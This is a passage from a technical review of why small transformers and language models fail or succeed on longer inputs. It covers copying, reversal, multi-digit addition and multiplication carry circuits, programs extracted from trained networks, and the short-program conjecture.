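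Position signals can mislead a network even when they were part of its training. Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) give evidence of this in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*. They trained small transformers on random strings of a's and b's. The tasks were to copy a string, swap its a's and b's, or reverse it. In the main experiments, every training string had 31 to 40 symbols.

All the networks failed as soon as strings exceeded 40 symbols. When copying or swapping, they mostly produced a correct beginning but stopped too early, while their reversed strings were wrong from the start.

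Untrained output positions can't fully explain the early stopping. In another version of the tasks, Zavoral and colleagues padded each training output to 70 symbols with a c followed by d's. Training then covered every output position up to 70, but on longer strings the networks still ended their answers too early and began writing the filler. A plausible explanation is that the networks had learned to write a d at positions such as 50, which had always contained a d in training. Zavoral and colleagues did not trace the mechanism. They suggest blocking the end symbol or the filler to see whether the network would continue the copy correctly, but they did not try this.

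The difference between copying and reversing makes sense if the networks find symbols by position. A copy always starts with the symbol at position 1 of the original, while a reversal starts with the symbol at the last position, which was always between 31 and 40 in training but is 50 for a string of 50 symbols. A network that has learned where to look only for the lengths seen in training would therefore get the start of a long copy right and the start of a long reversal wrong.

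The same reasoning would also explain why, on strings shorter than 31 symbols, networks trained only to copy usually succeeded and those trained to reverse did not. However, this explanation is retrospective, and the reversing networks were also handicapped by having only one layer, since the standard RASP analysis suggests that reversal needs two. They were still perfect or nearly perfect within the training domain.

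### Looking left and looking right

A lookup can also run backwards. To find the token to the left of T in F K B T M, the matching head attends to the position that holds T, rather than the one tagged T, and reads its tag, B. Veitsman and colleagues call this an anti-induction head. It uses the same tags as an induction head, so a transformer should in principle be able to look up tokens in either direction equally well. The theory that links short programs to length generalization also applies equally to both directions.

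Huang and colleagues extracted a program of this kind, with one extra step, from a network that copies strings backwards. When the network has just written T, T appears both in the original string and at the current position. The current position would normally be tagged with M, the token written before T, so the matching head could retrieve M instead of B. The network avoids this by tagging every position after the separator with the separator itself, so only the T in the original string has a useful tag.

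Veitsman and colleagues gave pretrained Llama and Qwen language models strings of 10 to 50 letters and digits, and asked for the token to the right or left of a query token. Every model retrieved the token to the right more accurately, at every length and with every prompt. Copying forwards was also easier than copying backwards. The gap remained when the prompt contained only examples, so the words "left" and "right" in the instructions did not cause it.

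Llama models showed a similar gap in a more practical task. Given a list of software changes with the newest first, they reproduced it almost perfectly in that order but were less accurate when they had to put the oldest first.

Veitsman and colleagues suspected that training on ordinary text favors the development of induction heads over anti-induction heads. To see whether models use both, they disabled each type while models copied short random strings without repeats. Disabling the induction heads ruined forward copying but barely affected backward copying, and the reverse was true for the anti-induction heads.

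These ablations show that each direction depends on its own circuit, but not that a difference in the circuits' strength causes the gap in accuracy. Fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) provides some evidence that it does. When Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, training on forward copying increased induction heads' attention to the relevant tokens, and training on backward copying did the same for anti-induction heads. The difference in accuracy between the two directions largely disappeared. However, the explanation came after the asymmetry was known, and nobody has used the strength of the two circuits to predict how large the gap will be in a new model.

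The fine-tuned models also show that direction and repetition are separate problems. Veitsman and colleagues trained them on examples of up to 100 tokens, with random position offsets, and tested them on examples of 101 to 200 tokens. The models copied perfectly in both directions when no tokens were repeated, but accuracy fell in both directions when some were, even though the models had learned the training examples without error.

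## Arithmetic on longer numbers

In the sum 55,555 + 44,445, the units column produces a carry and each of the other columns adds up to 9, so the carry passes through all five columns and the answer is 100,000. If the last digit of either number were 4 instead of 5, the answer would be 99,999. Because a single units digit can change every digit of the answer, a network that writes from left to right has to account for the units digits before it writes the first digit.

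Only a column whose digits add up to exactly 9 passes a carry along without producing one itself. Ten of the 100 possible digit pairs add up to 9, so a carry in a random sum has a one-in-ten chance of being passed along by each further column. Long carry chains are therefore rare in a training set of five-digit sums, and longer numbers allow chains too long to occur in that set.

### A circuit that looks two columns down

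Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, analyzed a one-layer transformer that adds five-digit numbers. To calculate a digit in the middle of the answer, its three attention heads collect information from three columns:

- from the digit's own column, the sum without any carry
- from the next column down, whether the sum is at least 10, exactly 9 or lower
- from the column below that, whether the sum is at least 10

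The feed-forward layer, which transforms the result at each position after attention, then combines the three heads' outputs. Quirke and Barez suggest that it has memorized the answer for each combination, but they didn't test this. Their ablations support the heads having separate roles. On sums without carries, disabling the head for the digit's own column raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while disabling either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

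The network calculates each digit separately and doesn't pass a carry from one calculation to the next. It can add 45 + 55, where the carry passes through one column, but not 445 + 555, where it passes through two. In the second sum, the thousands digit depends on a carry from the units column, three columns down, which is too far for the network to take into account. A network that followed the rule exactly would answer 0000 instead of 1000.

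The paper's introduction describes this failure as predicted by analysis and then confirmed by experiment. But Quirke and Barez point to the failure in graphs of the training loss as part of that analysis, so it's hard to tell how much they knew beforehand. The failure occurs on rare inputs of the trained length. They trained separate networks for 10 and 15 digits and did not test any network on a length it wasn't trained on.

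The circuit allows a numerical forecast, although they don't make one. The circuit should fail whenever one column produces a carry and the digits in each of the next two columns add up to 9. For random digits, the probability is 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.45%, for each column where this pattern could start. Five-digit numbers have three of these columns, so about 1.35% of sums should fail.

The follow-up study *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports that a one-layer network of this kind made 12,621 errors on a million sums, or 1.26%. That is very close to the forecast, but the forecast assumes random test sums and the same rule for every digit. For the top two digits, the original network used a more accurate method that Quirke and Barez did not work out.

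The follow-up's description of the one-layer circuit also differs slightly from the rule above. It gives the circuit's answer to 555 + 446 as 0901, whereas the rule gives 0001. A circuit that computed each carry from only the next column down would produce 0901, but it should fail on about 17% of random five-digit sums, far more than the measured rate.

Even if the circuit always found the right digits to add and applied the two-column rule perfectly to longer numbers, its error rate would be about 6% at 15 digits and 36% at 100, by the same calculation.

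### Leaving the carry undecided

Quirke and colleagues found that transformers with two or three layers can solve the problem by labelling each column "carry", "no carry" or "uncertain", where "uncertain" means that the digits add up to 9. An uncertain column takes its label from the column to its right. The units column is never uncertain because no carry can reach it, so every label is eventually settled. In 555 + 448, the hundreds and tens columns are both uncertain and the units column carries, so all three carry and the answer is 1003.

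They trained 46 networks to add, subtract or do both with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. They chose 60% of the training examples to include more of the cases that early networks got wrong, such as long carry chains. Twenty-nine networks made fewer than ten errors per million questions, and 27 of those could add. An automated search found the same set of sub-tasks in all 27, though different heads performed them in different networks. In one five-digit network, keeping only the parts that the search had identified preserved 94% of the accuracy, while keeping a random set of the same size preserved none.

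The algorithm is exact for numbers of any length, and a Python version completed a million additions without error. But each network was trained for one fixed length, and the circuit description can't be used to predict what it would answer for longer numbers. In a sample six-digit network, the parts that label the columns are spread over heads and positions in what Quirke and colleagues call a "semi-random order", which doesn't indicate which part would label a seventh column.

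### One digit of lookahead

Large language models also write sums from left to right. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) studied how three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters handle carries. Two of them, Mistral and Gemma, write one digit at a time. When these two were about to write the hundreds digit of an answer, probes of their activations found some information about the tens digit but very little about the units digit. Baeumel and colleagues therefore proposed that the models estimate each carry from the next column alone.

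Suppose the next column adds up to *t*, and the carry arriving from below is between 0 and *m*. Looking at that column is enough if *t* and *t* + *m* contain the same number of tens. With two addends, *m* is 1, so the only ambiguous value is *t* = 9:

- In 147 + 293, the tens column adds up to 13. The total is 13 or 14, so it carries 1 either way, and the first digit of the answer must be 4.
- In 147 + 255, the tens column adds up to 9. The total is 9 or 10, so the first digit could be 3 or 4. Only the units column, which adds up to 12, shows that it is 4.

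More addends allow larger carries. With four, *m* is 3, and the next column is ambiguous whenever its sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens column adds up to 28. With the carry from the units, the total could be anything from 28 to 31, so the column carries 2 or 3 into the hundreds and the first digit of the answer is 8 or 9. The units add up to 21, which brings the tens to 30 and makes the answer 901.

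To turn this into a predicted accuracy, Baeumel and colleagues assumed that a model guesses at random when the carry is ambiguous. They also gave every possible value of *t* equal weight. For two addends, *t* can take 19 values and one is ambiguous, so they predicted 97.4%. But 9 is the most common sum of two random digits and occurs 10% of the time, which lowers the prediction to 95%. In general, with *k* addends (up to ten) and random digits, the column is ambiguous with probability (*k* − 1)/10, and the expected accuracy is

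1 − (*k* − 1)/20

The table compares both predictions with the measured accuracy on the first digit of the answer, for prompts without a worked example:

| Addends | Prediction by Baeumel and colleagues | Prediction for random digits | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 94.6% | 97.1% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 90% | 87.8% | 85.1% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 79.2% | 83.4% |
| 6 | 77.3% | 75% | 64.3% | 66.1% |
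| 8 | 66.4% | 65% | 43.6% | 15.8% |
| 10 | 55.5% | 55% | 16.1% | 10.5% |

The predictions are reasonable for a few addends but much too high for many. Baeumel and colleagues report a better fit when the prompt included one solved sum. They suspect the models had little training in adding eight or more numbers.

These predictions also depend heavily on random guessing. With several addends, intermediate carries are far more common than extreme ones. A model that used only the next column but always chose the likelier carry would score about 95% with four addends and 93% with ten. Short lookahead alone therefore doesn't explain the steep decline.

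A test with two addends is more informative because the sums that should cause errors can be identified. Baeumel and colleagues made five sets of 100 sums with different carry patterns. When one digit of lookahead was enough, Mistral and Gemma both got the first digit right at least 99% of the time. When the tens column added up to 9, Mistral scored 77% on sums with a carry from the units and 71% on those without one, while Gemma scored 81% and 86%.

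The rule correctly identified the difficult sums, but its strict form can't be right. A model without information about the units digits couldn't distinguish these two sets, so any bias that raised its accuracy on one would lower it on the other, and the two scores should average 50%. They average 74% for Mistral and about 84% for Gemma, so both models must use the units digits to some extent.

The closest thing to an advance prediction about longer numbers concerns the third model, Llama 3. It writes three digits as a single token, and it had no trouble with the difficult three-digit sums. Baeumel and colleagues reasoned that six-digit sums would expose the same weakness at the boundary between two tokens. They predicted that Llama 3 would handle a carry that starts in the hundreds column, but not one that starts in the tens and passes through a hundreds column adding up to 9, as in 111,382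 + 111,634. Its accuracy on the thousands digit did drop sharply in the second case. Llama 3's training data probably included six-digit sums, though, so the prediction succeeded for a harder format, but not clearly for inputs outside the training domain.

### From three digits to six

*Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) did test an analyzed addition circuit on longer numbers. The networks were two-layer transformers trained on three-digit sums with totals below 1,000, and all reached perfect accuracy. Unlike the language models, they produced all the answer digits at once. The first layer adds the digits in each column and separates sums of at least 10 from smaller ones. Attention in the second layer determines which columns need a carry, and the final feed-forward layer adds it. When Kruthoff disabled that layer in one set of networks, most answer digits that needed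 a carry were exactly one too low, while the others were mostly right.

The networks failed "dramatically" on six-digit sums, though someone who knew this circuit might have expected it to work in any number of columns. Kruthoff then trained new networks on three-digit sums padded with zeros to six digits, and these got only 10–15% of real six-digit sums right.

Halfway through training, one of the new networks got about 20% of six-digit sums right. Its attention heads matched up the correct digits in all six columns, but in the three new columns its activations didn't clearly separate sums that needed a carry from those that didn't. With further training on three-digit sums, the attention in those columns deteriorated too, and accuracy fell to 2%. The padding had put only zeros in those columns, so nothing in training favored keeping a working adder there.

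This explanation is retrospective, but it shows that part of a mechanism can extend to longer numbers while another part doesn't. The missing part also took few examples to learn. When Kruthoff added 100 six-digit sums to about 150,000 three-digit ones, a newly trained network got 93% of six-digit sums right, though this put six-digit sums inside its training domain.

In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) tested a tiny transformer trained on all 10,000 two-digit sums. These sums include every combination of two digits and an incoming carry, so three-digit addition requires no new rule for any column. The network got 92% of the two-digit sums right when they were written as in training, such as 49+07=056. When Shintani added an extra leading zero to each number, as in 049+007=0056, accuracy on the same sums fell to 0.08%.

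Adding the rewritten sums to the training data reduced this problem and exposed another. In a sum of two-digit numbers, the hundreds digit of the answer is always 0 or 1, depending on whether the tens column carries. A network could learn to write only that carry in the hundreds place, without adding the hundreds digits of the inputs. It would then put 0 in the hundreds place of 241 + 320, where the correct digit is 5.

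The output scores strongly favored the flag over the correct digit, which is consistent with this account. Training on extra ordinary data did not reverse this preference, but training on the same number of examples chosen to break the pattern did. The network still got fewer than 5% of true three-digit sums completely right, because it now had trouble combining the upper digits with the lower ones. Shintani examined outputs and attention but did not trace a full circuit. Someone could have predicted the carry flag from the training data alone, since nothing in the data distinguishes it from a real hundreds digit.

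### Same training, different range

Other networks have generalized much further beyond their training length. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained transformers on numbers of up to 40 digits, and the best one got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. They wrote the numbers with the units first, so that each step needed only two digits and the previous carry. They also labeled digits of the same place value with the same symbol, which lets a network find them by lookup, and varied the position encodings during training.

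The best result came from ten training runs that differed only in their starting weights. All ten networks were perfect within the training domain and had almost the same training loss, but their accuracy on longer numbers varied widely. That accuracy also fluctuated during training, and the order of the training data could affect it greatly.

A mechanism found in one network may therefore not predict what another network trained the same way does with longer numbers. Quirke and colleagues' networks share a common set of sub-tasks, but the evidence for this comes from sums within each network's trained length. Two networks can share a circuit at those lengths and still differ in how well it works in a new column, as Kruthoff's network did at different stages of training. A forecast would have to rest on measurements from the particular network.

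Zhou and colleagues also found that errors were about equally common with and without a carry. When they trained networks on ten-digit numbers without the labels, the networks often failed on 11-digit sums because they added a digit next to the correct one. Long carry chains were not the main obstacle in this format. They may matter more when numbers are written in the usual order, where even the best positional encoding lost accuracy beyond 60 digits.

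Training on a related task can also help a network add longer numbers than those it was trained to add. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits, again with the units first. Networks trained only on addition failed on longer numbers. Some networks also trained on 32-digit versions of two simpler tasks, adding each column without carries and marking where carries occur, could add numbers of up to about 32 digits. Training on 32-digit subtraction had a similar effect.

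Addition did not improve when the longer task was to copy the first number, which uses the same format, so training on longer inputs was not enough by itself. When a longer task did help, the benefit stopped at about that task's length, and it varied between random seeds and during training.

Cai and colleagues looked for a mechanism by comparing the attention heads that the two tasks used. They disabled each head in turn to measure how much accuracy each task lost, and they also compared the attention patterns. Addition and subtraction became more similar on both measures at the stages of training when longer addition worked best. For copying the first number, neither measure tracked performance.

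This correlation is consistent with the tasks sharing a circuit, but Cai and colleagues did not make two tasks share heads and check whether range improved. A useful next step would be to measure the overlap on short sums in new networks, then use it to predict which can add longer numbers.

### Multiplication and larger carries

In multiplication, unlike in addition of two numbers, the largest possible carry grows with the length of the numbers. Each column of a long multiplication adds up several products of digits, plus the carry from the column before. The largest carry is 35 in 9,999 × 9,999 and 71 in 99,999,999 × 99,999,999. A network trained on four-digit numbers would have to handle carries larger than any it had seen, even if it located every digit correctly.

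Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, partly reverse-engineered a two-layer transformer that multiplies four-digit numbers with 100% accuracy. Its training examples initially included the intermediate steps, which the researchers gradually removed. The same architecture trained without those steps got less than 1% right.

In the successful network, first-layer heads attend to pairs of digits and store information about their products at earlier positions. Before the network writes an answer digit, second-layer heads retrieve the products for that column. Probes could read the column's running total, including the carry, from the activations. That total determines the answer digit and the next carry. In the unsuccessful network, the probes were much less accurate, and the middle digits of the answer did not respond correctly to earlier digits of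 the input.

Bai and colleagues used this analysis to choose a new training method. They trained a network to predict the running total as well as the answer, without showing it the intermediate steps, and it learned the task. Their prediction about training was correct, which supports the claim that the running total matters but doesn't establish what the network would do with five-digit numbers.

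*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a multiplication transformer that represents the carry into each column as an angle on a ring. Activation patching confirmed that the network uses this angle. The network got 89% of answers completely right when spaces separated the digits and 1% when they didn't. Almost all the remaining errors were off by one, which is what a slightly inaccurate angle would produce. Longer numbers would need more carry values on the ring, either closer together or in positions not used during training, so measuring the spacing might help predict errors.

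How numbers are laid out may matter as much as the mechanism. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that distant digits need to interact only because transformers receive numbers as a single line of symbols. If the digit products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighboring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough for multiplication. A model that repeats one local rule applies it more times to longer numbers, so its mechanism should be easier to extrapolate than a transformer circuit with separate parts for each digit.

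## Programs extracted from transformers and their behavior on longer inputs

Most circuits that researchers find in transformers consist of specific components acting at specific positions. A circuit for five-digit addition, for example, has no part for a sixth digit, so it gives no answer for six-digit addition.

A circuit extracted from a transformer on short strings may not determine how the transformer handles longer ones, even when it applies the same rule at every position. When a transformer copies a string, the token it needs next could be anywhere in the original, so a circuit for five-token strings needs a connection to the output from each of the five positions. The circuit doesn't determine whether a sixth position would have the same connection.

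A program can replace all five connections with one instruction, such as "find the position tagged with the current token and output the token there". This instruction gives a definite prediction of the network's output for a string of any length. The prediction may be wrong, because the network may not treat every position alike, but researchers can test it on longer strings.

### From weights to a program

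The copying and bracket programs described earlier came from Huang and colleagues' method for turning a trained transformer into a program. They are written in a dialect of RASP, the family of small languages that includes C-RASP. The method has four steps.

**Rewriting.** Each position starts as the sum of a token vector *t* and a position vector *p*. An attention head scores position *j* from position *i* by multiplying the two sums through a learned matrix *M*, and the product splits into four terms:

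(*t*ᵢ + *p*ᵢ) · *M*(*t*ⱼ + *p*ⱼ) = *t*ᵢ · *Mt*ⱼ + *t*ᵢ · *Mp*ⱼ + *p*ᵢ · *Mt*ⱼ + *p*ᵢ · *Mp*ⱼ

Each term becomes a line of the program, and further lines average the tokens and positions using the resulting attention weights. Later layers work the same way, with a separate variable for every route information can take through the network.

Layer normalization prevents the routes from being separated because it rescales each vector by the spread of its own entries, so the scaling factor changes with the input. Huang and colleagues replace this factor with a constant. If the network behaves the same with the constant, the program reproduces that behavior exactly.

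The program is very long at this stage. In a network with one layer and four heads, each head takes six lines (four score terms and two averages), for a total of 24. The program now has ten variables, two from the input and eight from the heads. The feed-forward layer adds one line and one new variable for each of these ten, and each of the resulting 20 variables needs a line to connect it to the output. Two closing lines bring the total to 56. Every further layer multiplies the number of variables by ten and the number of lines by about a hundred, because attention scores compare variables in pairs. With four layers, the program has 16,201,616 lines.

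Pruning gives every connection an adjustable gate. Closing a gate replaces the information on that connection with a constant, a form of ablation. An optimization procedure closes as many gates as it can while keeping the output close to the original network's. It prunes whole components first, then individual routes only among the remaining components, so it never has to write out the 16 million lines.

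The method then simplifies the program by trying to replace each learned matrix with a simple operation from a library, such as "same token", "one position back" or "every third position". It keeps a replacement only if the program still agrees with the network nearly as often as before. In the published programs, it replaced 34% of the attention-score operations, 30% of the output operations and 19% of the feed-forward ones. Huang and colleagues interpreted the remaining operations by inspecting the learned numbers.

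Huang and colleagues accept a program if it agrees with its network on at least 90% of inputs, and they choose the shortest accepted program. The program and network agree on an input only if they give the same answer at every position that counts towards the task.

For the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, the result is three lines long:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
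prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The first line averages over all the tokens, which gives each letter's share of the string. The second uses these shares as the scores for the possible answers. (The full second line also ignores special tokens such as the start marker.) The third turns the scores into probabilities. The letter with the largest share gets the highest probability, however long the string is. The one-layer and four-layer networks both reduced to these three lines.

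### Which networks yielded programs

Huang and colleagues trained all the networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols, with random position offsets, and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150 symbols. For each task they tried many network sizes and training settings and kept the one network that did best on longer inputs. They counted that network as generalizing if it got at least 90% of inputs with 101 to 150 symbols completely right.

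| Tasks | Generalized, program extracted | Generalized, no program | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 17 formal languages | 9 | 5 | 3 |

Every network in this comparison that yielded a program also generalized to longer inputs. For three of the nine programs for formal languages, however, someone who knew only the task could have predicted this. These three programs use no attention. One is for strings made only of ones, where the same symbols may always come next. In the other two, the current symbol alone determines what may follow.

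The match between generalization and extraction was also less tidy when Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random seed:

| Task | Programs extracted | Networks that generalized |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 |
| Majority of bits | 10 | 10 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 2 | 0 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 |
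| Sorting | 10 | 10 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 7 | 10 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 |
| Copying backwards | 9 | 8 |

At least three networks generalized but yielded no program. At least three others yielded a program but did not generalize, which is possible because the agreement score pools inputs of all lengths up to 150. A program can agree with its network on 90% of all inputs even if the network gets fewer than 90% of the longest ones right.

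### How closely the programs matched

Huang and colleagues don't report agreement separately for longer inputs. If lengths are spread evenly up to 150, a third of the inputs have more than 100 symbols. A program that agrees with the network on 90% of all inputs could therefore agree on only 70% of these longer ones, if it matched the network on everything shorter. With 99% agreement overall, the minimum is 97%.

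The table below compares the final programs with a much simpler forecast, that the network always answers correctly. The last column averages the network's accuracy over the three length ranges (up to 50, 51–100 and 101–150), so it shows roughly how often that forecast would have been right.

| Network | Accuracy, 51–100 | Accuracy, 101–150 | Agreement with its program | Agreement with the correct answer |
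|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter, one layer | 99.7% | 98.4% | 99% | 99.4% |
| Most frequent letter, four layers | 100% | 99.7% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Interleaved majorities, two layers | 99.6% | 91.7% | 80% | 97.1% |
| Interleaved majorities, four layers | 98.5% | 97.9% | 97% | 98.8% |
| Counting, one layer | 100% | 94.8% | 92% | 98.3% |
| Counting, two layers | 100% | 99.3% | 86% | 99.8% |
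| Sorting | 100% | 100% | 90% | 99.3% |
| Brackets nested up to 12 deep | 100% | 97.4% | 99% | 99.1% |

None of these programs clearly beats the simpler forecast, and several do much worse. Two of them, for interleaved majorities and counting, fall below the 90% standard. They had met it after pruning, with 92% and 94% respectively, but lost accuracy when simple operations replaced the learned matrices.

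When a network is nearly always right, a program can predict its output better than simply assuming it is always right only by reproducing its mistakes. The three-line program for finding the most frequent letter can't do this. It is always right when one letter occurs more often than any other and the arithmetic is precise enough, so it disagrees with the one-layer network on exactly the strings that the network gets wrong. The automata extracted from recurrent networks had the same weakness.

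The programs are still useful for explaining how the network gets its answers, which a correct forecast alone doesn't do. But high agreement between the program and the network on a task the network has mastered is weak evidence that the program would predict an error.

### What an advance prediction would need

Like the copying and bracket programs, the others came from an extraction that used inputs of up to 150 symbols, so none of them is an advance prediction. But Huang and colleagues also tried extraction using only the training lengths. They chose six networks that were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 symbols but did badly on inputs of 101 to 150. Five got none of the longer inputs right and one got 50.8%. A simplified version of the network now met the agreement standard for three of the six, but for the other three, making layer normalization constant still reduced agreement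 to almost zero.

The three simplified versions that had matched their networks on shorter inputs failed to predict the networks' outputs on longer ones, where layer normalization began to matter. One possible reason is that averages over a longer text vary less, which changes the spread that layer normalization divides by. A constant that fits at length 50 may then be wrong at length 150.

This is the closest the study comes to an advance prediction, but it covers only networks already known to fail. A proper test would use networks that nobody had yet tested on longer inputs. Researchers would extract a program from each network using inputs of up to 50 symbols, record the program's answers on longer inputs, and only then run the network on them. They would compare how well the program predicts the network's answers with how well one would do by assuming the network is always right, focusing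 on inputs where the two predictions differ.

The ten counting networks would be a good first test of whether programs extracted using only short inputs can predict which networks generalize. All ten had the same design and training data, but only one generalized. Always predicting failure would be right nine times out of ten, so the test should focus on whether extraction can identify the network that generalized.

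In a more specific test, the network sorts a list of distinct numbers in increasing order, so at each step it needs the smallest number above the one it has just written. In the extracted program, attention is strongest for numbers slightly above the current one and weaker for larger ones. If there is no larger number, attention spreads out, which causes a later step to end the answer.

This suggests that the network might stop too early when the gap between neighboring numbers is large, because the next number would attract little attention. Gaps are larger in short lists. Ten numbers drawn from about 150 are about 14 apart on average, while 100 numbers are about 1.5 apart. The network should therefore do better on longer lists, and it did, with 97.8% accuracy on lists of up to 50 numbers and 100% on longer ones.

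Huang and colleagues don't draw this connection, and it was made after the results were known, but it leads to a prediction that can still be tested. A list of 80 numbers with none between 40 and 90 should be harder for this network than an ordinary list of 80, and the typical error should be stopping at the gap. The forecast that the network is always right doesn't predict either effect.

Some extracted programs can't make predictions for inputs of every length. One program checks whether a string contains an even number of a's by comparing the current position with the position of the start token, using a function taken from the trained network that is undefined for positions the network doesn't have. A rule such as "every third position" is defined for any position. Replacing a learned matrix with a simple rule can therefore let a program make predictions for longer inputs, but they will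 be reliable only if the network also follows the rule at those lengths.

### Is failed extraction a warning?

Failed extraction might itself be a useful warning that a network will fail on longer inputs. Extraction failed for 11 of the 28 networks in the first table, and six of those 11 did not generalize. The other five did, as did all 17 networks for which extraction succeeded.

The five networks behind the false alarms all scored 100% at both 51–100 and 101–150 symbols. One had learned the three-zeros rule from the section on state tracking. Another had learned brackets nested up to three deep, although Huang and colleagues extracted programs for depths of two, four and twelve. Extraction failed for all five because the method couldn't make layer normalization constant without changing the network's answers. This is a limitation of the method and doesn't show that the network's rule breaks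 down on longer strings.

Most of the correct warnings of failure were unnecessary because four of the six networks had not fully learned the task even at the training lengths. Their accuracy there was 50% on binary addition, 93.9% on parity, and 68.1% and 98.9% on two of the formal languages. A fifth network scored 88.3% on the longest strings, just below the 90% cut-off. The clearest failure that did not show at the training lengths was in the network for copying random two-symbol strings.

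Another problem is that these extractions used the longer inputs. Anyone who can run the network on those inputs can measure its accuracy directly and doesn't need a warning. Warnings based only on short inputs would have missed three of the six networks in the restricted test.

One of the false alarms may still point to a real weakness, because the network's perfect score might not hold on strings with long runs of 2s. In that language, a string is valid if its last symbol other than 2 is a 0, so after a long run of 2s the network has to look far back to find that symbol. Random test strings rarely require this. If all three symbols are equally likely, a given stretch of ten symbols is all 2s about once in 59,000 cases. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design hard tests for this language, and theory suggests that no C-RASP program can recognize it.

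### The short-program conjecture

A different approach starts from the task and doesn't examine the trained network at all. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

- **Realizability.** A single transformer can compute the correct next token at every input length.
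- **Simplicity.** Someone can write that computation as a program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP.
- **Diversity.** The training data rule out any shorter RASP-L program that gives the right answers in training but wrong ones elsewhere.

This is based on a simple model of learning in which a transformer finds the shortest program that fits its training data. The training data for the two-digit addition network described earlier do not meet the third condition, because a program that writes only the carry in the hundreds place fits every sum.

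The standard example is counting. Given 2 and 5, the network must write 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. A short program can do this by writing the first number and repeatedly adding one until it reaches the second. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 60 numbers counted almost perfectly on sequences of up to 150. In a broader comparison, transformers generalized well only on tasks with short RASP-L programs. The test inputs in that comparison, however, were just ten symbols longer than the training inputs.

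Zhou and colleagues also used the conjecture to improve performance on longer inputs. Addition and parity have no short program in their usual formats, so the team changed the formats and added intermediate steps to allow one. Networks trained on the new versions generalized. This is stronger evidence for the conjecture than sorting known results into two groups, because the conjecture guided the choice of format before training.

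They present the conjecture as a tool for prediction and don't claim that the trained weights implement the short program. But Huang and colleagues extracted short programs from many of the networks that generalized, which makes the proposed explanation more plausible.

However, the conjecture gives the same forecast for every network trained on a task. Counting is its standard example, yet only one of the ten counting networks trained with different random seeds generalized. The task can show that generalization is possible, but whether a particular network generalizes depends on its weights.

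There is also some judgment in deciding whether a short program exists, since failing to find one doesn't prove that there is none. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, replaced this judgment with a mathematical condition. They considered an idealized form of training:

1. For each maximum length *n*, consider the transformers that give the right answer on every input of up to *n*/2 symbols.
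2. Choose one whose complexity is as low as possible, or very nearly. Complexity here includes the number of layers and heads, numerical precision, the size of the weights, and attention between distant positions.

They proved that this procedure eventually produces transformers that are correct on inputs up to length *n*, and whose complexity stays below a fixed limit, if and only if an idealized transformer with unlimited input length can solve the task using position only locally (such as "one step back") or periodically (such as "every third position").

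This is because transformers of limited complexity can implement only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, and once *n*/2 passes that length, the algorithm no longer fits the training data. When *n* is large enough, only correct algorithms remain.

The theorem doesn't give the value of *n* at which this happens, so it doesn't establish whether training on 50 symbols is enough. It also assumes that the model performs perfectly on all shorter inputs and that training favors low complexity, which ordinary training does only roughly.

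The idealized transformers differ from most real ones in another way, because they multiply attention scores by the logarithm of the input length. This removes the dilution described in the first section. If the right token's score is higher than all the others by *g* before the multiplication, its weight at length *L* is

1 / (1 + (*L* − 1) / *L*ᵍ)

With *g* = 2, this is 94% at length 16 and 99.8% at length 400. A transformer without this correction may lose accuracy on long inputs even if it implements the right program.

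Even so, theories of this kind have had some predictive success, as C-RASP did in the comparison by Altabaa and colleagues. The position rules in many of the extracted programs are also local or periodic, as the theorem requires.

Researchers can also start with a program that theory suggests and look for it inside a trained network. In *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, Lu, Schmidt and Zhao did this for adding one to a binary number. The program fetches each bit, checks whether all the lower bits are ones, and flips the bit if they are. The researchers located the activations that seemed to hold the result of each step and swapped them between inputs. In at least 95% of cases, the network's output changed as it would if the network were running this program. But they trained separate networks for each width from 8 to 24 bits and tested each at its own width, so the experiment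 doesn't show what any of the networks would do with longer numbers.

### Hundreds of generated tasks

In most tests of the conjecture, people chose the tasks and may have favored ones that suit it. *Beyond Memorization* (Cheng, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, avoided this risk by generating tasks automatically. The generator combined RASP-L functions in many ways and kept only the shortest program for each distinct behavior, which produced 1,382 tasks on strings of zeros and ones. Cheng trained six-layer transformers on 137 of these tasks, chosen mostly for their varied outputs.

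The networks almost never produced a completely correct answer for strings of 41–50 or 91–100 symbols. Cheng concludes that the results don't support the conjecture.

Part of the problem was knowing when to stop. In one task, the network had to find the most frequent symbol. Zhou and colleagues had asked for that symbol once, whereas Cheng's version required the network to repeat it until the output was as long as the input:

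| Version of the task | Accuracy, 41–50 symbols | Accuracy, 91–100 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| One-symbol answer | 98% | 92% |
| Answer as long as the input | 0% | 0% |
| Answer as long as the input, correct length supplied | 93% | 90% |

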